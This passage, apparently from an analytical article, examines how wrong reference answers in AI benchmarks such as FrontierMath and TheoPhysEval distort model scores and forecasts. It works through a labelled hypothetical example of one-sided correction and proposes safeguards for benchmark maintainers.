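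Corrected problems may be easier than the rest, as they were in Humanity's Last Exam, because models had failed them for reasons other than difficulty. Epoch AI also has to run the model again when a problem's wording changes, and results vary between runs. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5 solved an average of 29% of the problems per run, but 35% in at least one of two runs. If results on Tier 4 vary as much, chance alone could move a score on 41 problems by about five points in either direction. Settings also affect scores. GPT-5 had scored 25% before Epoch AI let it use ten times as many tokens.

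### Why a stable ranking doesn't rescue the scores

If 40% of the problems are faulty and no model matches their reference answers, a model that solves 90% of the sound problems scores 54%, and one that solves 60% scores 36%. These scores rank the two models correctly but are far too low.

People also used the scores to forecast progress. In October 2025, Epoch AI published a projection in which models would reach 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026. On the old version, a model that never matched a faulty reference answer could score at most 56% to 59%, too low to meet the projection. On version 2, Fable 5 had passed 70% by 12 June, so the projection came true on that version.

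Faults can also distort comparisons within one version. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while only Epoch AI has access to the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the 28 and 50% of the 20, whereas a model that had memorised solutions should do better on the 28. Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting. GPT-5.4 Pro showed the same pattern, with 25% and 55%.

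Part of this gap could arise because the faulty problems were unevenly split between the two parts. If 15 of the 19 faulty problems were among the 28, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 7 of the 13 sound problems there (54%) and 11 of the 16 in the other part (69%). Version 2 allows a better test, because a model that had memorised the old solutions would tend to repeat the old answers on problems where Epoch AI has since changed the reference.

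### TheoPhysEval: 49 right out of 50

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research calculations from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to gravity. The answers had to be easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI. The researchers asked the specialists for the hardest problems they could think of, but kept those that AI agents could solve, so filtering for difficulty did not raise the share of wrong reference answers.

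Many contributors changed a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem is to find the Page time of a model black hole, roughly when information begins to come out of it. The problem uses four spacetime dimensions instead of the five in the published calculation. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the equations and solve them numerically.

This method produces new problems, but it also makes mistakes easy to introduce. The contributor must change every formula that depends on the number of dimensions, and no journal referee or reader has checked the new result.

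The researchers turned the answers into numbers so that marking wouldn't depend on a model's judgment of whether two formulas are equal. For example, one specialist asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The researchers added values for the material and the particle, and asked for the rate at two particle masses. An automated analysis of the answers later showed that two of the 50 prompts didn't specify a convention. The grading key now accepts the choices that the tested agents made, but a future solver that makes another reasonable choice could still be marked wrong.

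Five AI agents attempted every problem once with web search and once without it:

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

At first Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. The main text doesn't give the number of cases, but each was worth two points. If there were three, Astra's score on the original key was 92%. The corrections would also have raised the score of any other agent that had solved one of these problems.

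The one problem that Astra still failed was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. Nobody else solved it either. The researchers admit that the solution plays on the terms in the prompt, but they kept the problem because real research data can be just as imprecise. Astra's failure may therefore be due more to the wording than to its ability in physics.

Having Astra check a reference is cheap compared with up to a day of an expert's time. Its 50 attempts with web search cost $116, or about $2.30 each. But its objections are sometimes wrong. Without web search, it rejected two sound problems as impossible, but solved both with it.

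### When only one model's objections count

TheoPhysEval's corrections were probably right, since the specialists agreed to them. But even if every correction is right, a maintainer's choice of which references to review can favour a model. If people review only the problems on which one model was marked wrong, that model's score can rise but not fall, because the wrong references it happens to match are never reviewed.

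Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 problems have wrong reference answers. Models F and G each answer 810 of the other 900 problems correctly. On the 100 with wrong reference answers, each model gives the right answer to 70, repeats the wrong reference answer on 20 and makes a different mistake on 10. Both models have a true accuracy of 88% but score 83% on the original answer key.

The maintainer now reviews the 170 problems on which F disagrees with the key. The reviewers make no mistakes and correct 80 references. F gets credit for its 70 right answers among these, and also keeps the marks for the 20 wrong references it repeated, so it scores

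810 + 70 + 20 = 900, or 90%

If G's mistakes are independent of F's, G is right on 56 of the 80 corrected problems. It also matches 4 of the 20 wrong references that remain, so it scores

810 + 56 + 4 = 870, or 87%

F and G are equally accurate, but their scores are now three points apart. The earlier formula for the bias, e(s − r), gives the same result. The error rate e has fallen to 2%, but F matches all the remaining wrong references (s = 1, r = 0), so its score is two points above its true accuracy. G matches 20% of them and gives the right answer to 70% of those questions (s = 0.2, r = 0.7), so its score is one point below its true accuracy.

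Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when a strong model presents a convincing argument. If they wrongly accept F's answer on 9 of the 90 sound problems it failed, F gains nine more marks and G loses about eight. Reviewing the disagreements of both models works much better:

| References reviewed | F's score | G's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 83% |
| Where F disagrees, with perfect reviewers | 90% | 87% |
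| Where F disagrees, and reviewers wrongly accept 10% of F's mistakes | 90.9% | 86.2% |
| Where F or G disagrees, with perfect reviewers | 88.4% | 88.4% |

The last option requires about 267 reviews instead of 170 and leaves only four wrong references, which both models match.

Deleting the disputed problems doesn't avoid the bias, because the favoured model had failed all of them. GPT-5.6-Sol's tiny lead on PHYBench is open to doubt for the same reason.

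In TheoPhysEval the effect is probably small. Its answers are numbers that a model can't guess, so Astra would rarely repeat a specialist's mistake by chance, although some contributors used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Chandra and colleagues also give a specific reason for each of Opus 5.5's four failures with web search. At least two of these were not caused by a wrong reference answer. In one, the model took the starting data from a related paper instead of from the prompt, and in the other it ran out of tokens.

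Chandra and colleagues also report that no other agent solved a problem that Astra missed when it had web search. This is weak evidence of how far ahead Astra is. It would be expected if Astra were the best of the five agents, but reviewing reference answers only where Astra disagreed with them would also make it more likely.

In FrontierMath, every model's score rose and the ranking stayed similar, which suggests that the review did not strongly favour one model. These results can't reveal wrong reference answers that all the models also give.

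### Safeguards against one-sided correction

The simplest safeguard is to review every solver's disagreements with the key, including those of weak solvers, and a random sample of problems on which the favoured model matched the key. In the example, F matched the original key on 830 problems, and 20 of those reference answers were wrong. A random sample of 100 of these problems would contain two or three of the errors on average, enough to suggest that the review has missed some, though about one sample in 13 would contain none.

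Whoever settles the dispute should solve the problem before seeing either answer, or at least compare the two answers without knowing which is the model's. A second specialist is useful even when the problem's author is willing to admit a mistake, because the author can also be persuaded by a wrong argument.

Agreement among models should not decide whether a reference answer is wrong. One FrontierMath contributor told Epoch AI that models probably fail his problem because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, the truth turned out to be more subtle. A maintainer who followed the models on that problem would replace a correct reference answer with a common mistake. On the Page time problem, three of TheoPhysEval's five agents calculated lengths when the problem required areas, at least when they had no web search.

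An independent calculation is stronger evidence, especially if it uses a different method. If the dispute is about a general statement, the model can write a proof that a computer can check, as Epoch AI requires in FrontierMath Erdős.

When a problem changes, every model needs to be graded again on the same version, and if the wording changed, every model needs to attempt the problem again. In January, Epoch AI decided to rerun the problem only for models scoring above 10%, which saved money but gave weaker models no chance to gain the point. This shortcut matters little when a revision changes one problem in 48, but much more when it changes 12.

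Publishing the old and new answers with a reason for each change would let outsiders check the corrections. Maintainers of a private benchmark can't do this without giving away its answers, but they can publish the number of changes by type of fault, the number of flags that reviewers rejected, and each model's score before and after. An outside auditor could also check a sample in confidence. Epoch AI has since started auditing other organisations' benchmarks through a project called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality.
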